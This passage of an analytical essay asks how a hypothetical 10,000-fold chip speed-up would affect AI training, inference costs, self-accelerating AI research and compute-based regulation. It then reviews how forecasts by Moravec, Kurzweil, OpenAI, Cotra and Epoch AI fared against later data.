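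Amdahl's law applies here too. If a model spends 50 minutes writing a program and the tests take 10 minutes on ordinary processors, faster chips can make the whole attempt at most six times faster. The developer could get more attempts per day by buying more processors and running many tests at once.

Even with more processors, however, the model has to learn from one round of attempts before it can make better ones in the next. A thousand rounds with 10-minute tests take at least a week. If each round requires a day's wait for a chemical reaction or a customer's reply, a thousand rounds take almost three years. Developers can let rounds overlap, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

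Faster chips would therefore help most with board games, proofs and short programs, where the result comes back in seconds. A robot learning to handle real objects would gain far less, unless its developer could replace the objects with an accurate simulation, which faster chips could run.

### The cost of using a larger model

If training alone becomes faster, the developer gets a model with 204 trillion parameters and has to run it on the old chips. Each token takes about 4e14 FLOP. An H100 working as efficiently as in the baseline run would produce 1.4 tokens a second. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost about $400, compared with $4 for the baseline model. Real costs would be higher because chips are harder to keep busy during inference. Storing the parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of about 2,500 H100s.

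A company with many users could give each of them very little output from the larger model. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.7 million H100s and around a billion users. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute that year for inference. If half of that capacity ran the larger model continuously, each user could have about 100 tokens, or 75 words, a day, compared with about 10,000 tokens from the baseline model.

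The developer could reserve such a model for a few valuable problems, or use it to generate training text for smaller models that customers can afford. It could instead train a smaller model from the start. If the cost per token could be at most ten times today's, that model could have about 20 trillion parameters. But training it with the full 5e30 FLOP would take 40,800 trillion tokens, ten times the amount that already looked unobtainable. A speed-up limited to training therefore makes the data shortage worse for a developer that needs an affordable product.

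### If inference speeds up too

With the faster inference chips in the running example, a million tokens from the larger model cost about 4 cents. The larger model could write 100 times as many tokens as the baseline model while working on a problem, for the same price.

The developer could instead keep the baseline model and let it reason 10,000 times longer. By Ord's exchange rates, 1,000 times more inference is worth 100 times more pre-training, so 10,000 times more inference is worth about 460 times more pre-training. Using the speed-up to train a larger model on the same text was worth only 9 to 57 times more pre-training, so longer reasoning could be the better use of the chips when text is scarce. GPT-4o's limit of about ten minutes suggests that longer reasoning helps less on the hardest problems, since a model that lacks the necessary ability doesn't acquire it by writing more.

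The speed-up could also be used to run more copies of a model. Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could run about 2.4 million copies of the baseline model at 50 tokens a second each. The same number of faster chips could run 240 million copies of the larger model at that speed.

A single copy would gain much less speed, because a model writes one token at a time and each token has to pass through every layer in order. The delay per layer that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for in training covers both a forward and a backward pass. If writing a token takes half that delay per layer, a model with 100 layers needs at least 1.8 milliseconds per token. That limits the copy to about 550 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Better inference hardware could shorten the delays, but most of a 10,000-fold gain would go into work that copies can do in parallel.

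### AI that speeds up its own development

Some of those copies could do AI research and so supply some of the labour that the extra experiments need. The most detailed evidence on how much this helps today is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

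METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

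METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of it (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), but stressed that this number is very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and METR found only early signs of models doing important work alone.

Individual workers reported much larger gains. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times normal, on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one worker doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. If coding is half of research and AI multiplies the output of code by eight, a formula like Greenblatt's gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8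 times.

Outsiders can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but argues that AI caused less than half of it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips speed up research too. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar share. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since most research compute goes to other things. If Tadepalli is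 right, research depends heavily on chips, and a hardware speed-up would accelerate it more than METR's figures alone suggest.

A feedback loop can exist without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They calculated that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure has been rising. They published this estimate two months before METR's assessment and describe both the model and the data as very uncertain.

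In the running example, the index rises by about 39 points. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, compounded, research would become 29 times as productive. That is a large one-time gain even if the loop then fades, but the estimate applies a rate from a few years of data to an improvement far larger than any in those years.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that gets more AI labour out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of research tasks only people can do. Faster chips by themselves only add AI labour. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks and no task could replace another, unlimited AI labour would make research at most ten times faster. Speeding it up further would take a model that could do some of the remaining tenth. The larger model might be able to, which is one reason to train it even if it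 is expensive to run.

### Sudden or gradual arrival

A hardware overhang exists when the available chips could support far more capable AI than anyone has built. Capability can then jump without new hardware, as soon as developers learn to use the chips they have. A long pause in training would create an overhang if chip makers kept improving their products. An overnight 10,000-fold speed-up would create a very large one.

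Ordinary growth leaves more time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 6.6 years. It would probably take longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If they started with 20% of world capacity and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled each year, they would use about 80% of it within five years. From then on, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. In that time, developers would release many intermediate models, and other people could find those models' faults and prepare for the next ones.

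After a sudden speed-up, a cautious developer could recreate part of this sequence by first training models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the baseline compute. With the delays that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, all three would take about 19 days, a short wait before a run of 100 days or more.

Testing the models would take much longer than training them. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one company, and spent much of that time on interviews, discussion and analysis. Reviews of that length after each of the four models would take 44 weeks in total. A rival that skipped the intermediate models and the reviews could finish the largest model in a third of that time.

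### Thresholds in FLOP

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Even with gradual growth, such thresholds soon cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

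A sudden speed-up would remove most of the financial barrier to crossing the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP. At the baseline run's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $10 million. On chips 10,000 times faster at the same hourly price, it would cost about $1,000, and 100 chips could finish it in five hours. Data wouldn't stop many developers either, because the run needs only about 6 trillion tokens. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 1e23 FLOP. With the faster chips, even a developer that had used only 1e21 FLOP could cross the threshold on the same budget.

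Lawmakers could multiply the threshold by 10,000, which would keep the number of regulated developers about the same. But that would exempt new models trained with as much compute as Grok 4, even though training on faster chips doesn't make a model less capable. Leaving the threshold at 1e25 FLOP would keep those models covered but could give regulators far more developers to supervise. The better choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to identify models with dangerous abilities or the few companies with the largest budgets. Neither threshold would cover a smaller model that became more capable by reasoning 10,000 times longer, because that compute is used after training.

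## How earlier forecasts from hardware speed turned out

People have forecast AI progress from computer speed for about fifty years. They usually estimate how much computing a human-level machine needs, then extend the hardware trend to find the year it reaches that amount. Some of those years have passed, and enough has happened since the later forecasts were made to check the numbers behind them.

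A forecast based on hardware speed can fail because hardware improves faster or slower than expected, because the estimate of the computing required is wrong, or because something other than hardware limits progress. The forecast's final date doesn't show which of these happened, and two errors can cancel out, so each input needs to be checked separately.

### Computers and brains

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making these estimates in the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls counting the brain's switching operations and arriving at about 1e12 a second. AI researchers' computers then performed a million, so the estimate seemed terribly pessimistic. His 1988 book *Mind Children* raised the figure to 1e13. The book predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them, according to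 *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known critic of such forecasts.

Moravec based his later estimates on the retina, the best-understood part of the brain. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina does the work of 1e9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

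The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached 1e13 operations per second in 2008, but that date is probably too late, because Moravec put the fastest machines of 1998 at a few trillion already. Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power holds up fairly well as an estimate of the computation needed to run a large model. At 50 tokens per second, the 2-trillion-parameter baseline model uses about 2e14 FLOP per second, twice his figure.

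Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010 failed because it left out the compute needed for training. A computer that performs 1e13 operations a second would complete about 9e19 in a 100-day run. The baseline run took 5e26, so Moravec's requirement was too low by nearly seven orders of magnitude, even with the methods of 2025. Yudkowsky points out that Moravec could hardly have foreseen this. In 1988 programmers wrote most AI systems by hand, and nobody knew how to train networks with more than a few layers.

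According to Yudkowsky, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil said in 2001 that matching a human brain takes 2e16 operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. Large computers passed it easily. Together, the baseline run's 100,000 chips sustain almost 3,000 times that speed.

Kurzweil's error was in the hardware trend, since cheap computers did not reach the 2e16 operations per second he forecast for $1,000. An H100 performs about 2e15 8-bit operations per second at its peak, so it would have had to sell for $100 to match the forecast, which is what it costs to rent one for 50 hours. Epoch AI estimated that a dollar spent on chips in 2023 bought about 4e17 FLOP over their lifetime, so a $1,000 machine that lasted three years would average about 4e12 FLOP per second, or 1/5,000 of the forecast speed.

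### Two trends in compute

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. This was more a measurement than a forecast, but extrapolating the trend would soon have given wrong predictions. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* calls the finding too aggressive and mentions evidence that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published the finding.

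GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train in 2020. Five more years of 11.5-fold annual growth would have produced a run of about 6e28 FLOP in 2025, roughly 130 times the baseline. This didn't happen because it would have cost too much. If chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending has to grow almost eightfold a year to keep up the trend. At that rate, a run that cost $3 million in 2020 would have cost about $80 billion in 2025, compared with an estimated $490 million for Grok 4.

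The 2016 forecast for IBM's analog chips also failed on hardware, since the 30,000-fold faster chip still doesn't exist.

A more cautious estimate, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2022), did better. It started from 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed that this would rise tenfold every five to ten years, as it had for decades. The baseline run got about 1e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, which matches the faster end of that range. But the estimate allowed 20 to 50 years for training runs to reach between 1e28 and 1e34 FLOP. At the fivefold yearly growth seen since 2020, the largest runs would pass 1e28 FLOP in 2027. The author had expected budgets of a billion dollars or more, but later.

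Prices can also depart from their long-run trend for a while. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the cost of a given amount of compute had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but that the price of renting an H100 rose by 50% in the first half of 2026 because demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report included the cost of training, which Moravec had left out. It estimated the year in which a developer could afford enough compute to train a transformative model. Since nobody knew how much compute that would take, Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Kokotajlo's trillion-fold thought experiment was meant to probe this forecast.

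| Anchor | What it is based on | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
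| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made a model better. It is about a second for predicting the next word but might be years for running a company, in which case each change would take far more compute to test.

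All of these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then estimated when developers could afford that much compute. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She estimated a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and about a 78% chance by 2100.

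That median is still in the future, but Scott Alexander has checked the inputs behind it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 review by John Crox of a related model. Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute. She ignored the lengthening of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year when she had assumed 30%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, while her inputs implied 3.6-fold.

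A simple division shows how much this matters. The medium-horizon anchor was eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cover eleven orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold a year (her rate in Alexander's comparison) | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold a year (as measured) | 11 | 2031 |

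Every row uses the same requirement. Crox found a similar result with Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Using the measured growth rates moved that version's median from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought a broad ability would be harder to improve than a narrow benchmark. That adjustment accounts for less than a third of the error on a log scale, since even the study's rate is an efficiency gain of only about 68% a year. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the old image benchmark, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

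Cotra had written that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other input, and a blogger called Nostalgebraist singled it out as weak. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain trends. A range for algorithmic progress would have shown how strongly the forecast date depended on it.

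The anchors are harder to test than the growth rates because transformative AI hasn't arrived. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, the baseline run's 5e26 FLOP would equal about 1.2e29 FLOP in Cotra's terms. Effective compute would then have passed the lifetime anchor around 2024. There was no change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so that anchor was probably too low. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium-horizon anchor in 2030 and the long-horizon anchor in 2033.

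### How Cotra revised her forecast

Cotra's own view in 2020 was close to the model's. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). In that update she moved the 15% date to 2030 and the median to about 2040, because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more optimistic about training on short tasks, and seen AI improve faster than she expected.

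In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she recalls predicting in January that by the end of the year the best AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people 24 hours. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, and she raised her prediction to more than 100 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026, with no humans needed. With less than a month left, that looks very unlikely. METR found in October that Anthropic's researchers still used models mostly as assistants.

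Some newer forecasts keep Cotra's framework but drop its comparisons to biology. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses METR's measurements of task length to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated programmer. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for such a programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

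### Deriving the requirement from a scaling law

In its Direct Approach, published in 2023, Epoch AI dropped the comparison with brains and asked how much compute it would take to train a model whose scientific writing a human judge couldn't reliably tell from an expert's. Epoch AI reasoned that such a model could automate much of science.

The formula from Gundlach and colleagues divides 2.65 by the model's reducible loss to get the number of tokens an ideal observer needs to tell the model from a perfect predictor. People need more text than an ideal observer, and Epoch AI assumed that they need about 53 times as much.

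With the published *Chinchilla* constants, the larger model in the running example has a reducible loss of 0.023. An ideal observer would need about 115 tokens to detect it, and a human judge about 6,000. With the refitted constants, the judge would need almost 16,000. Epoch AI puts an average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, so the larger model would just pass the human judge at that length, if the scaling law holds and the developer finds enough data.

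However, the required length is a judgement, and Epoch AI's 80% interval for it is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Passing at about 21,000 tokens, the middle of that interval on a log scale, would take about 2e34 FLOP with the published constants and 3e31 with the refitted ones. The factor of 53 is also a guess, from an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

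Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper limit, since developers might automate research without imitating human writing so closely. It therefore moved the requirement closer to 1e25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, so that a requirement of 1e32 FLOP, for example, became 1e30. The model, which also included trends in spending, chips and algorithms, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. Epoch AI said that these dates were not its researchers' overall views.

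It is too early to judge the median forecast, but one input, spending growth, has been accurate so far. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million and expected spending to grow by 146% to 246% a year. The $490 million estimate for Grok 4 implies growth of about 183% a year. The requirement has not yet been tested, and it is the input most likely to be wrong.

### Yudkowsky's objection

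In his essay, an imagined conversation with forecasters, Yudkowsky argues that estimates of when human-level AI will arrive fail if they are based on biology, whichever quantity they use. In his view, the date depends on how much hardware exists, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of the first but have no graph for the other two. He notes that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He thinks the same is true of computation.

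Yudkowsky also checked Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, methods from before 2017 should match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. He found this implausible, and later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him. The older LSTM networks they tested needed up to 29 times as much compute as Transformers.

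Cotra's defenders replied that she never assumed developers would take the brute-force approach whose cost she estimated, which was to train one enormous model with 2020 methods. By the time somebody can afford that approach, somebody will probably have made it or a cheaper one work, so her date is a rough upper limit. They also defended Moravec, whose guess of 2010 was arguably closer than the common view in 1988 that human-level AI was nowhere in sight.

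An upper limit is useful only if the brute-force route would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that too. He expected the GPT design to level off at about GPT-4's ability. That now looks wrong, since GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend from smaller models predicted, and pre-training loss has fallen further since. He also doubted that mixtures of experts would prove useful, and some of the largest models now use them. But he had offered this technique as an example of how one new method could throw off Cotra's calculation, so its success supports that argument even though it counts against his prediction.

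Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but he gave few dates of his own. The clearest was 2030, on which he offered a bet at even odds, "not totally seriously", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

People still dispute whether Yudkowsky was right for the right reason. He expected new methods to replace the existing ones before 2050. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that no such change has happened, that scaling laws have mostly held, and that deep learning succeeded sooner than Cotra expected. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the reasoning models of 2024 were the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because they improve by using more compute for each answer. A commenter on that post answers that these models provided roughly two years of progress cheaply but soon become more expensive than hiring people.

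Epoch AI's index shows that reasoning models sped up progress, but they aren't the main reason Cotra's dates were wrong. The threefold yearly gain in training efficiency in Alexander's comparison would have brought her dates forward by many years even without reasoning models.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* also criticizes the averaging of anchors. Multiplying five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically gives an answer wrong by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. This doesn't help if one of the guesses is irrelevant to the question. The evolution anchor mostly counts the nervous systems of nematode worms, which the post takes as a sign that the method had become detached from reality. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel, so removing them hardly changes the median. That explains why the median is stable but gives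 no independent reason to believe the anchors in the middle.

On balance, Yudkowsky's criticism of the compute requirement holds, because nobody has been able to work out from the brain or evolution how much compute transformative AI needs. His broader claim, that such models provide almost no information about timing, seems too strong. With one input corrected, Cotra's framework would have led people in 2020 to expect rapid progress within a decade, which would have been more useful than most of what they heard at the time.

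### Where each forecast went wrong

| Forecast | What it implied | Source of the error | Size of the error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI around 2010 | Requirement | Nearly 7 orders of magnitude; at least 16 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | A brain's computing power for $1,000 in 2023 | Hardware trend | Up to 3.7 orders of magnitude; at least 3 years |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute growing 11.5-fold a year | Hardware trend | About 2 orders of magnitude by 2025 |
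| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI affordable around 2052 | Something else: algorithms | About 2.4 orders of magnitude by 2025; perhaps 20 years |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Transformative AI around 2029 | None yet | Unknown |

OpenAI's trend is in the hardware group because it concerned the supply of compute, although spending drove much of it. Cotra's forecast was off by 20 years only if current forecasts of around 2030 are right. If transformative AI takes until 2045, her original median will have been quite good, but partly because a mistake about how much compute is required cancelled her mistake about algorithms.

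The most successful predictions were about quantities with a long, steady record. Moravec had decades of data on computer speed, and Cotra had similar data on prices. Chip makers and their customers also plan years ahead, which makes sudden changes less likely. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) was also right on a more basic point, that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get better hardware. Most of the field organised itself around that idea only much later.

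### What the record means for a 10,000-fold speed-up

Kurzweil and OpenAI misjudged how fast computing would grow. The running example avoids that error because it assumes the speed-up, but projections from it could still contain the kinds of error that Moravec and Cotra made.

Four orders of magnitude is a large increase in compute, but it is smaller than some past errors in estimating how much was needed. If the supercomputer Moravec predicted for 2010 had been 10,000 times faster, a 100-day run on it would still have provided almost 600 times less compute than the baseline. Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. The larger run of 5e30 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.2e33 in her terms, which exceeds the central estimates of anchors with 30% of the weight. It falls short of the estimates for the medium and long horizons, which have another 50%, and far short of the estimate for evolution.

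The faster effective compute grows, the fewer years an error in the compute requirement adds to or subtracts from a forecast. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude in 3.9 years. At Cotra's rates for the period after 2025, that takes 10 years. A forecaster who gets the requirement wrong by a factor of 100 is off by about two years at the first rate and five at the second. After an overnight speed-up, the same mistake could make the forecaster wrong about whether the larger model is transformative at all.

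The running example also assumes that algorithms stay fixed, but Cotra's dates were off because of algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after about eight and a half years they would have increased effective compute by as much as the entire hardware speed-up.
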